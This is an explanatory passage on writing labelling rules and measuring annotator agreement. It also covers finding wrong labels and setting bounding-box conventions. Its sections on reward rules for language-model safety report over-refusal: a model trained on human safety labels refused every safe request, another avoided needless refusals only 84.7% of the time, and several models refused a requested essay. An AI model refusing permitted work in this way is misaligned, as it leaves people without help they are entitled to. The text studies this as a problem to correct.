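Both approaches can also take a lot of work. Prescriptive rules grow long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Descriptive labels need many annotators for each case, drawn from the population whose views matter. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of toxic language that used 641 annotators for 15 examples.

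### Asking about facts or about violations

Recording the length of a scratch separates the facts from the verdict. A similar approach could be tried with rules about things that are harder to measure, with annotators answering simple factual questions and a program deciding whether the rule has been broken. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same answer as asking annotators about the violation directly.

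The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules on dogs, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of crowdworkers answered yes or no to whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group read the rule, decided whether the image or comment broke it, and then picked the features that justified their decision. For each code, 20 people from each group labelled each of 2,000 images or comments.

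The factual questions produced more violations, although the two procedures should logically agree. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The two groups differed by a statistically significant amount on 37.8% of the meals, and on 63.3% of the meals for which the factual answers were divided. Telling the group that answered the factual questions what the features were for, such as judging whether meals were "healthy and wholesome", didn't close the gap.

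Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong verdict could harm someone. Part of the gap might also come from how the answers combine. If an annotator wrongly says "yes" one time in ten to each of three independent questions, and one "yes" is enough for a violation, 27% of the meals that comply with the policy will be labelled as violations (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271).

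The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against direct judgements on new cases. In all four settings, models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from removing 50% to 95% of the training data. These errors are systematic, so more labels of the same kind won't correct them.

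This comparison counts the direct judgement as correct, which is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce human judges' decisions. If a school wants to apply its sugar limit to the letter, the lenient judges may be wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is right, so a team has to decide this when it states what the labels are for. The danger is smaller for scratches because annotators can measure the length with a ruler, although an annotator estimating by eye might still be lenient when the pill would otherwise be destroyed.

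The terms in these two studies are easy to confuse. Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for labels built from factual questions. By that definition, both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches are descriptive, because even annotators given the detailed guidelines judged whether a post was hate speech, not whether its author had broken a platform's rules.

### Disagreement that a rule would erase

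All of this assumes that agreement is worth having. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) lists "detailed guidelines help" among seven myths about annotation. Aroyo and Welty found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators had to make choices they didn't believe in.

One example comes from a 2002 project that labelled relations between people and places. A sentence in its data said that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". The project's guidelines treated geographic relations as static, so annotators had to label her as located in the capital, although on a natural reading she has just left it. Everyone who follows the guideline will agree on the wrong label.

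Their other examples show that forcing annotators to agree on one answer can hide useful information. All the annotators agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus described a treatment. They split over another sentence, which said that DDT controlled the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. That sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't say so. The disagreement is a useful warning that the sentence is a poor example of the relation, and a rule that imposed one answer would hide it.

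Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates mistakes, such as lapses of attention, from what she calls human label variation, where more than one answer is plausible. Assuming a single right answer makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?", but often not for "Is this comment toxic?". She cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. She also warns against keeping only the cases on which annotators agree, because this wastes data and can make the trained model worse.

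The problem in the Lewinsky example comes from one bad guideline, and a better one would fix it. The DDT sentence is harder, since any rule for it would be somewhat arbitrary. An arbitrary rule may still be necessary, because a moderation system has to either leave a post up or take it down. But a project can usually adopt such a rule and still keep the evidence that labellers disagreed.

The easiest way to preserve disagreement between annotators is to keep every annotator's label, even if training uses only the majority label computed from them. Nobody can recover the individual labels from the majority label later. Plank asks dataset creators to release individual labels, along with details such as who made them and how long they took.

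A project can also train on the distribution of labels, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did with small photographs. Plank reviewed such methods and found that learning directly from individual labels had shown more promise for images than for language, though she considered the evidence scarce. The distribution must come from enough people. If 70% of the relevant population would call a comment toxic, the share among three random annotators has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 3), or about 26 percentage points. With 15 annotators, it is about 12 points. Aroyo and Welty found that 15 was also the smallest number at which the overall pattern of answers in their medical texts stabilised. The shares will include mistakes as well as opinions, and Plank describes separating the two as an important and largely overlooked problem.

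Third, the rule can name whose judgement counts. Röttger and colleagues mention a project on the harassment of women journalists in which women journalists did the labelling. The question could then be whether most women journalists would call a message harassment, which has one answer even when individuals disagree. Choosing the group is still a judgement, but readers of the rule can see and object to it.

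### Written principles for language models

Developers of language models write principles about which answers are better, and human annotators or AI graders apply these principles to produce rewards. Gaps in the principles cause the same trouble as gaps in the rule for pills. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked answers to people asking about self-harm. Some preferred answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere.

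The researchers instead broke the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, which they called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language that criticizes the user's request". For each kind of request, the policy determined which combinations of propositions were ideal, less good or unacceptable. For instance, a refusal of a criminal request should contain a short apology but no moralising. Mu and colleagues had found that language models classified single statements more accurately than they rated a whole answer against a long policy.

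To tune the grader's instructions, the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand. The largest grader's mean accuracy on these was 93.6%, and the smallest one's was 43.8%. The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p was

R(p, c) = R₀(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + …,

where R₀ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and each φ is a number from the grader, such as the probability that a proposition is true. The researchers fitted the weights w so that better answers under the policy outscored worse ones.

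In a blind evaluation by team members, the resulting model gave safe answers 97.3% of the time and avoided needless refusals 97.0% of the time. A model trained on human safety labels gave safe answers 100% of the time but avoided needless refusals 84.7% of the time. The evaluation covered only 353 prompts, and the evaluators knew the policy well, so it tested how well each model followed the policy rather than whether the policy was right.

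The human labels were originally even worse. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The annotators had collected a variety of answers, as instructed, but the instructions didn't specify how often a safe request should come with an example of a bad refusal. Only a third of the safe requests had one, and the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers fixed this by replacing one answer to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

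This gap differs from an unclear class because each ranking could be right while the set as a whole trained the wrong behavior. A pilot with the annotators would probably have missed it. The episode also shows why revision is easier with automatic graders. They can apply a corrected instruction to all the data at once, whereas correcting the instructions for people may mean discarding or re-collecting their labels.

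Balagopalan and colleagues also broke a policy into facts, and this caused the problem in their experiment. The two results are compatible because Mu and colleagues wanted to enforce a written policy and had decided in advance how the facts should combine. A developer who wanted the model to match people's overall judgement of an answer would need to collect some of those judgements and compare them with the combined score. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that essay writing, for example, would be harder to split into rules.

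OpenAI has published its general principles in the Model Spec since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the document handles conflicts and borderline cases. Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. If a developer limits a chatbot to one haiku per reply and a user asks for three, the chatbot should write one. The Model Spec also includes short examples, often close to a decision boundary, that show both a good and a bad answer. OpenAI may revise the document when staff find a passage that reasonable people could read in different ways.

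Levels of authority do not resolve every conflict between rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, points out that rules at the same level can still clash.

### Searching a specification for contradictions

A pilot with a handful of annotators can't cover everything that people might ask a chatbot, so Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate difficult cases and look for disagreement in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests in which an answer would have to favour one value over the other. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. The researchers also made versions in which the user leaned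 strongly towards one value. Removing failed attempts left over 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus, itself one of the twelve, wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then placed all twelve answers on the scale. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores, using the larger of the figures for the two values. They set the threshold at 1.5, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. In a subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

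Models from different companies may disagree only because the companies want different things, so Zhang and colleagues compared five models from OpenAI. Three graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked the answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. When all five models fail on the same request despite answering it in different ways, the Spec may leave no acceptable answer. By majority vote of the graders, this happened in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

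Some of these cases were contradictions. Under the Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid helping with harm. When a request could serve either research or harm and isn't on the Spec's list of restricted content, a grader can fault a model whether it answers or refuses. Levels of authority don't resolve this, because it isn't clear whether the higher rule applies. In other cases, the Spec was too coarse. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some models suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others offered no alternative, but all the answers passed.

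The graders are also annotators, and they disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1%, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%, and κ for the three was 0.42. One parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. A sentence on whether omissions count as inaccuracy would resolve this disagreement, as a line about chips did for the pills.

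The percentages are a rough guide to where the Spec needs work, not a count of its contradictions. Five models from one company might fail together because of how the company trained them. The graders could also count an answer as a failure just because they found its compliance ambiguous. A search for disagreement can also miss problems on which the models agree. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the Spec's commitment to presenting views from across the spectrum, though the Spec also has rules about factual accuracy that favor refusing.

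OpenAI has since built its own test of the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses, each with a short note on what would count as compliance. To check the notes, people labelled invented answers as compliant or not, and a grader applied the notes to the same answers. When the grader disagreed with a human label, a reviewer decided whether the note, the grader's reading of it or the label was wrong.

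Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, but some of the rise was to be expected, because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. An old model's score under a new rule depends on both how well the model learned the old rule and how much the rule has changed. Recording the rule's version number with each label makes it possible to separate the two effects.

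## Measuring agreement and finding contradictory labels

A team can check whether annotators apply a rule the same way by assigning some items more than once and mixing in items with known correct labels.

| Check | Faults it detects | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Double annotation: two or more people label the same items without conferring | Different readings of the rule, and slips | A mistake that they all make |
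| Repeated items: one annotator gets the same item again some weeks later, unannounced | Drift in that person's standards, and slips | A wrong reading that the person sticks to |
| Known-answer items | Departures from the intended rule, even shared ones | Faults on kinds of case that the known items leave out, and mistakes in the known answers |

Double annotation and repeated items are more informative together. If two annotators follow the same rule and differ only through random slips, one annotator's two passes over the pills should differ about as often as the two annotators differ from each other. If the annotators disagree on 12% of the pills, but each changes only 2% of their own labels on a second pass, slips explain little of the disagreement. The two are probably following different rules, and asking them to be more careful won't help. The gap between passes has to be long enough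 for annotators to forget their answers.

Known answers are easy to get for scratches, because someone can measure them with callipers. For hate speech, the "known" answer is usually a panel's judgement. Teams also tend to pick items that the panel found easy, so annotators' scores on them overstate their accuracy on borderline cases. A short test is weak evidence either way. An annotator who gets one label in ten wrong will still get all 20 known items right 12% of the time.

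### Correcting agreement for chance

Annotators A and B label the same 100 pills. Both mark 45 as defective and both pass 35, while A alone marks 15 and B alone marks 5. They agree on 80 pills, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Some of this would happen even if they labelled at random. A marks 60% of the pills and B marks 50%, so if their choices were unrelated, both would mark 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the pills and both would pass 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved:

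κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

In a second batch, defects are rare:

| Batch | Both mark | Neither marks | A only | B only | Agreement | Chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common defects | 45 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Rare defects | 2 | 90 | 4 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.29 |

The annotators agree more often on the second batch, yet κ is less than half as high because B marked only two of the six pills that A marked. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) shows that when one class is rare, κ comes close to this share, which here is 2/6 or 0.33. The paper also argues that the low value is appropriate. Two people who barely looked at the pills could agree on most of them by passing nearly everything, so a defect label should be judged by whether annotators find the same defects.

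Measuring agreement on rare classes also takes far more items. By the usual large-sample approximation, a 95% interval for κ runs from 0.44 to 0.76 in the first batch and from below zero to 0.76 in the second, though the approximation is crude there. The content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, as summarised by Artstein and Poesio, recommends a sample large enough that chance alone would produce at least five agreements on each class. That takes 20 pills if each annotator marks half of them, and about 1,400 if each marks 6%.

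### Many annotators and missing labels

Cohen's κ compares two annotators who labelled all the same items. In a larger project, several people have usually each labelled part of the data, and Krippendorff's alpha can deal with this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Suppose three annotators labelled five pills as follows:

| Pill | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect | defect | defect |
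| 2 | OK | OK | – |
| 3 | defect | OK | defect |
| 4 | OK | – | OK |
| 5 | defect | – | – |

Pill 5 is excluded because it has only one label. That leaves ten labels, five of each kind. Each label's disagreement is the share of the other labels on the same pill that differ from it. This is 0 for every label on pills 1, 2 and 4. On pill 3 it is 1/2 for each "defect" and 1 for the "OK", for a total of 2. The observed disagreement is the average over the ten labels, 0.2. If all ten labels were shuffled randomly among the pills, two labels would differ 5/9 of the time, or 0.556. So α = 1 − 0.2/0.556 = 0.64.

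Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others. For lengths in millimetres, the distance between two labels might be the squared difference, and for bounding boxes it might depend on how little the boxes overlap. The choice of distance changes the result. In an example by Artstein and Poesio with three kinds of utterance, treating one kind as halfway between the other two raises agreement from just under 0.80 to 0.82.

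Published kappas for more than two annotators are often Fleiss's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, much as α does. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooling when judging a labelling procedure that other people will also use. The choice seldom matters much. In the batch with common defects, for example, pooling gives 0.596 instead of 0.600.

### Why no single value certifies a dataset

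Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". Computational linguists have long aimed for a coefficient of 0.8 and accepted 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Both numbers come from Krippendorff, who offered the lower one very cautiously in 1980 and by 2004 called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers use a different scale, on which 0.6 to 0.8 counts as substantial agreement.

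The disagreement about thresholds is hard to settle because the same value of κ can result from random mistakes or from patterned ones like those that misled the network in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations. Artstein and Poesio accept that κ is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from the labels, but reply that agreement studies are meant to provide evidence that the labels correspond to something real. We need that evidence even when a pattern is learnable, and annotators who can't agree provide little of it.

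Agreement is weaker evidence that labels are right than disagreement is that some are wrong, because annotators who all use the same wrong cut-off can have a κ of 1. Artstein and Poesio compare this to witnesses who agree because they share a prejudice but are still wrong. Two people correcting a program's suggested labels will also agree wherever they both leave a bad suggestion unchanged, and long-standing colleagues may agree because of unwritten habits. Discussing items before labelling them makes the agreement score useless as a test of the instructions, so annotators have to finish labelling a pilot before they discuss it.

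A single score can also hide where annotators disagree. Artstein, in a chapter on agreement, recommends using agreement studies to look for patterns in the data, not just to accept or reject a labelling scheme. If annotators disagree mainly about chipped pills, for example, knowing that is more useful than knowing that κ is 0.75 for the whole set.

### Searching a finished dataset

Many datasets have only one label per item, so nobody can calculate agreement. Contradictions can still turn up between items.

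**Near-duplicates.** *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The collection is the standard benchmark for sorting documents into types and has 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. The phrase "image not available" appears on 494 pages, 375 of which are labeled "advertisement". On 54 placeholder pages in the test set, all 45 classifiers that the researchers had trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement", even though 11 of the pages had a different label. The classifiers had learned the majority label, which was also wrong because a placeholder fits none of the categories.

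The usual way to find near-duplicate images is to compare perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that nearly identical images share. Larson and Leach argue that this misses two scans of the same page with different scanner noise and two copies of the same form with different details filled in. They instead used CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers, to find the ten training pages most similar to each test page. They kept a pair if a second program found at least 100 matching points in the images and the texts were similar enough. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, this method kept 82.9% of the true matches and no false ones.

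The paper measured how much of the test set recurs in the training set (about 35%), but a team looking for contradictions can compare the labels within each pair. Whether different labels are a contradiction depends on the task. Two copies of the same invoice form should get the same document type, but they may need different labels for whether the bill is overdue.

In text, a program can find contradictory labels by searching for places where the same word appears in exactly the same context but has different labels. *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation* (Dickinson and Meurers, 2003) applies this method to a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which every word is tagged with its part of speech. The phrase "to ward off a hostile takeover attempt" occurs more than once in the collection, and "off" is tagged as a preposition in one place and a particle in another.

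Dickinson and Meurers's program first lists every word that has more than one tag somewhere in the collection. It then extends each of these by one word to the left or right, and keeps the longer string only if it also recurs with different tags. It repeats this until no string can be extended further. The longest string it found in these articles was 224 words. The same word can correctly have different tags, since "can" is a noun in "a can of beer" and a verb in "I can play". Dickinson and Meurers therefore used two rules of thumb: a difference is more likely to be an error if the matching text is long, and less likely if the word is at the edge of that text. For example, "joined" at the start of a match may follow "has" in one place and not in the other, which changes its correct tag.

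The program found 2,495 tagging differences in matches of at least six words, and the researchers judged 2,436 of them (98%) to be errors. Of the other 59, 57 were at the edge of the match. In 140 of the errors, the tags clearly should have been the same, but the tagging guide didn't settle which was right. For example, "Brothers" in "Salomon Brothers" was tagged as a singular name 42 times and as a plural one 30 times. These errors need a new rule before anyone can correct them.

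The search is precise because it matches only identical wording, but this also means it can't find a mistake in a phrase that occurs once. *Error Detection and Correction in Annotated Corpora* (Dickinson, 2005) extended the search to labels for sentence structure. A similar search would work on rewards, by listing identical answers to the same prompt that received different scores.

If a project stores the annotator, date and guideline version with each label, it can compare the share of each label between groups. Suppose each annotator labelled 500 randomly allotted pills, and about 30% of the pills are defective. The share each annotator marks as defective should mostly fall within four percentage points of 30%, so it is worth asking why an annotator marked 40%. If that annotator got all their pills from one factory, those pills might really be defective more often, and the project can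 only check this by having other annotators label the same pills. A sudden change on one date often means that annotators started to interpret the labelling rule differently. Storing the guideline version also makes it easy to list the labels that a revision affects.

Some patterns are visible only across many items. Larson and Leach's annotators spent about two years on the full collection, working in batches from one category at a time. They found press releases in both "news article" and "presentation", but didn't notice that more were in "presentation" until they had reviewed much of both categories.

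### Confident learning, step by step

When items don't repeat, you can use a trained model to find labels that seem out of place. *Fisher Rank Inflation* does this with a score for memorised examples. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) described in *Confident Learning* and released as a software package called cleanlab. The method needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities.

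1. **Get out-of-sample probabilities.** Divide the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and have it predict the fourth, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. Otherwise a large network could memorise a wrong label and then predict it with confidence.
2. **Set a threshold for each class.** This is the average probability that the model gives to a class over the items that carry its label. Suppose it is 0.90 for "OK" and 0.70 for "defect".
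3. **Count.** Put each item in a table by its given label and its likely true class, which is the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several do, take the most probable, and if none does, leave the item out. A pill labelled "OK" with a 0.75 probability of "defect" counts as a likely error. With 0.60, it counts as nothing, although the model thinks "defect" more probable than "OK".
4. **Scale up the counts.** Suppose 1,000 pills have the label "OK", and 800 of them count as OK, 40 as defective and 160 as neither. The estimated number of wrong "OK" labels is 40/840 of 1,000, or about 48.
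5. **Rank the suspects.** One good order subtracts the highest probability of any other class from that of the given label, and starts with the lowest result.

The separate thresholds matter when a model is more confident about some classes than others. In this example, a pill labelled "defect" isn't flagged as a possible labelling error when the model gives "OK" a probability of 0.85, because it usually gives "OK" a higher probability than that for pills that really are OK.

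Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones under three conditions. The errors must depend only on the true class, each class's correct label must be more common than any wrong one, and the model's probabilities must not be too far off. The first condition rules out systematic errors in the sense used here.

### How often flagged labels are wrong

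Detectors are better at finding label errors that experimenters introduce than mistakes that people make. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports the chance that a detector ranks a wrongly labelled photograph as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this chance was above 99% for labels flipped at random, even when 60% of them were flipped, and between 90% and 97% for people's mistakes.

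Even with figures this high, most of the labels a detector flags can be correct. A detector with a ranking score of about 96% might catch 90% of the wrong labels and also flag 10% of the right ones. If 50 labels in 1,000 are wrong, it flags 45 of them and 95 correct ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged labels are correct.

People had reviewed every label in the collection, so Larson and Leach could measure directly how well confident learning finds bad labels. They applied it to the 40,000 test pages with 11 models. The review had found 11.8% of these labels wrong or doubtful, but confident learning estimated between 2.0% and 6.0%. Of the pages it flagged, 40% to 57% had a bad label, but it found only 11% to 23% of all the bad labels. Simply flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found more of the bad labels (24% to 38%), at about the same precision.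 The model with the highest test accuracy found the fewest bad labels.

Other work also suggests that detectors and people notice different errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the errors people recognised in CIFAR-10 and those confident learning estimated. Confident learning can still help find errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used it to pick out suspect labels in ten well-known test sets, had people check them, and concluded that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. This figure is a lower bound because nobody checked the other labels.

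Newer detectors may find more label errors. The method in *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a network's internal features instead of its final probabilities, and tests whether an item's features fit its labeled class better than another. The paper reports that the method found markedly more errors in several sets of medical images, with no loss of precision. In one example, further training on the corrected data cut test errors by 33.8%.

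### When the model has learned the mistake

Suppose 100 of the photographs of road users show cyclists by day. The annotator who counts cyclists as pedestrians labelled 95 of them, and the annotator who follows the intended rule labelled five. A model trained on these labels predicts "pedestrian" for a daytime cyclist with a probability of about 0.95. A detector then accepts the 95 wrong labels and ranks the five correct ones as the most likely errors. A team that accepts the suggested corrections removes the contradictions but makes all 100 labels wrong.

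This is the main weakness of any detector that relies on a model trained on the labels it is checking, including Dataset Cartography, which *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares with confident learning on three Russian datasets. Dataset Cartography tracks how a model's predictions change during training, but the model still learns from the same labels.

Larson and Leach attribute the poor results on their documents to this weakness. In their review, 31% of the pages labelled "letter" were mislabelled, and when another category was correct, it was "memo" 84% of the time. The training and test sets contain the same mistake, so a model learns to label memos of this sort "letter" with confidence. Confident learning found only 12% of the wrong labels among the test pages labelled "letter". Of the 54 placeholder pages, all of which are mislabelled, it would tend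 to flag the 11 that differ from the majority and miss the 43 labelled "advertisement".

The error rate depends partly on the reviewers' own criteria. The collection came without label definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote criteria based on what they found in it. For instance, they assigned cheques to "budget" because cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages they first reviewed and 3.8% of the invoices. They admit that the line between letters and memos is often unclear, and their reviewers' κ on a sample of 1,500 documents was 0.74. Even with other criteria, cheques would still have had two different labels in the original collection.

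When people check a random sample of labels against the written rule, they can find errors that don't look suspicious. Larson and colleagues reviewed 16,000 training documents and put the error rate at 8.1%. A later review of the whole training set, which counted errors the same way, found 9.0%. Confident learning underestimated the rate by a factor of two to six. A random sample of 400 items is enough to measure an error rate near 10% to within about three percentage points.

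### Language models as label checkers

A general-purpose language model may not have been trained on the labels it checks, so it may not share their mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used four language models to judge whether one text was factually consistent with another. It averaged the models' probabilities over several prompts and compared the result with the original label. In one item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to check was "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98.

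The researchers took 160 items from each of four datasets, and the models disagreed with 182 of the 640 labels. Two of the researchers re-examined the disputed items and found that 84 of the original labels, or 46%, were wrong. The share of disputed labels that were wrong ranged from 28% in a set of paraphrases to 62% in a set of dialogues. Where the models' confidence was above 95%, it was more than two thirds. Newer models may do better than the old ones in this study. But the two reviewers looked only at disagreements, so they did not count any mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators.

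| Search | Flagged items that proved wrong | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same context (Dickinson and Meurers) | 98% | Unknown |
| Confident learning on scanned documents (Larson and Leach) | 40–57% | 11–23% |
| Language models, any disagreement (Nahum and colleagues) | 28–62% | Unknown |
| Language models, confidence above 95% (Nahum and colleagues) | Over two thirds | Unknown |

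The data differ too much for the rows to rank the methods, though they do show why someone has to look at the suspects.

More recent projects use language models in the same way, to decide which labels people should check. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, and found errors in about 42% of the 375 items it checked. Language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher when measured against the corrected answers. The paper also describes a system that sends people the items most likely to be wrong, and reports that this greatly reduces the work of review without making it worse. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), which deals with chest scans labelled from radiologists' reports, points out that when the language model disagrees with a label, the model may have misread the report and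 the label may be correct.

If a model similar to the checker wrote the labels, the checker may well repeat that model's mistakes. Agreement between them would then be as uninformative as agreement between two annotators trained by the same person.

### Deciding disputed labels

In adjudication, someone with authority over the rule decides what a disputed label should be. The adjudicator should first judge the item without seeing the existing labels, because a confident suggestion is hard to ignore. Nahum and colleagues' two experts worked separately, in shuffled order, and saw neither the original label nor the models' answer. They discussed an item only if they disagreed. Adjudicators should also receive some undisputed items. If they see only disputed ones, they will start to expect errors, and nobody will learn how many wrong labels the search missed.

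A majority vote can't replace adjudication when annotators follow different rules, because it only shows which rule more of them followed. As in a pilot, the adjudicator needs to find out why they disagreed, because if the rule has a gap, the rule needs to be revised as well as the label.

The adjudicator also needs more options than the original classes. Larson and Leach's reviewers found three kinds of error: 3.8% of all documents belonged in a different category, 5.2% fitted no category, and 1.5% fitted several. They couldn't settle a further 1.0%. So about half of the errors had no correct label among the original classes. Those documents need a new category or must be removed from the dataset. It is sensible to keep the old label and the reason for the change alongside the new label, in case a later version of the rule reverses the change.

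### Deleting correct labels by mistake

Automatically removing or flipping flagged training labels, without adjudication, sometimes works. Nahum and colleagues improved their trained models by up to 4% this way. But it can also remove or flip correct labels on unusual cases, because a model gives those low probability too. If one pill in 500 has a scratch under its coating, the model may never have learned that these scratches count as defects, and the detector will flag the correct labels on those pills along with the real mistakes.

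According to Larson and Leach's figures, confident learning flagged 9.0% of the test pages labelled "presentation", but only 29% of the flagged pages had a bad label. Deleting them all would have removed about 66 pages with bad labels and 158 with good ones, and those 158 were 6% of the category. "Presentation" includes slides, speeches and press releases, so the losses might fall mainly on its less common kinds. Northcutt and colleagues compensate for deleted items by giving more weight to the remaining items in each class. This preserves the class's overall weight, but it can't restore a kind of item that has been deleted entirely.

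Deleting examples from a test set is worse than deleting them from a training set, because it removes cases that are hard for the model and so raises its score whether or not the labels were wrong. Before deleting anything, a team can break down the planned deletions by class, source and annotator, and have someone look at any group that would lose much more than the rest. If there is no time to check a rare case, keeping it is usually safer, because one wrong label among thousands does little harm and the case may be the model's only example of its kind.

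## Keeping bounding boxes to one convention

A convention for bounding boxes settles in advance the choices an annotator has to make: whether there is an object to label, what class it belongs to, how many boxes it needs and where each edge goes.

| Choice | A case that splits annotators | A rule that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Tight or loose edges | A van's wing mirror adds a strip of background to the box | The box touches the outermost visible part, mirrors included |
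| Hidden parts | A parked car shows only its bonnet | Box the visible part only |
| One box or several | Forty people sit in a stand | One box each for the 15 largest, and none for the rest |
| Smallest object | A car on the horizon is eight pixels wide | No box if either side is under 12 pixels |
| Reflections and pictures | A face appears on a poster | Box reflections, but not pictures |
| Class boundaries | An SUV could be a car or a truck | SUVs are cars |

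The right convention depends on what the detector is for. A driver-assistance system may need boxes that include the hidden half of a car, while a program that counts cars doesn't.

The rules for a single class can get long. Ma, Ushiku and Sagara's *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* defines a chair as a piece of furniture with a back that seats one person. Annotators should box folding chairs and single-seat sofas, but not stools, wheelchairs or auditorium seats. They should box a chair that appears in a mirror or on a television, but not one in a painting. Stacked chairs each get their own box, and a cushion stays outside the box if it is separable from the chair. Even these rules are unclear about two-seat sofas, which don't fit the definition but aren't on the list of exclusions either, since that list mentions sofas for more than two adults. A hurried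 annotator could either box a two-seat sofa or skip it.

A rule about edges also needs a tolerance, which should depend on the object's size. The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If a box extends two pixels too far on every side, its IoU with the correct box is 0.96 for an object 200 pixels square, but only 0.69 for one 20 pixels square.

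### Thirty images in ten thousand

Ng describes a project to inspect steel sheets in which two annotators boxed specks differently in about 30 of 10,000 images. How much this affects the detector depends less on the percentage of images involved, 0.3%, than on how many other images contain specks. The 30 will hardly matter if there are thousands of others, but if there are none, the detector has no consistent examples of a speck to learn from.

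A spot check would probably miss this. A random sample of 200 images has a 55% chance of containing none of the 30. Even if it contains one, the reviewer will see a reasonable box. A reviewer who compares every image with a speck side by side will see the problem much more easily.

Suppose one annotator drew a box around each of three specks while the other drew one box around the group. Three boxes and one box can't be sensibly averaged, so a detector trained on both might produce all four. One of those four boxes is then wrong if the test image is labelled the first way, and three are wrong if it is labelled the second way.

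### A box that fits neither convention

The edge positions of different bounding boxes can be averaged. Suppose half the annotators include a lizard's tail in boxes 300 pixels wide, and the other half leave it out and draw boxes 200 pixels wide. The boxes have the same height and left edge, so their IoU is 200/300, or 0.67. Nothing in the photographs indicates which group labelled them.

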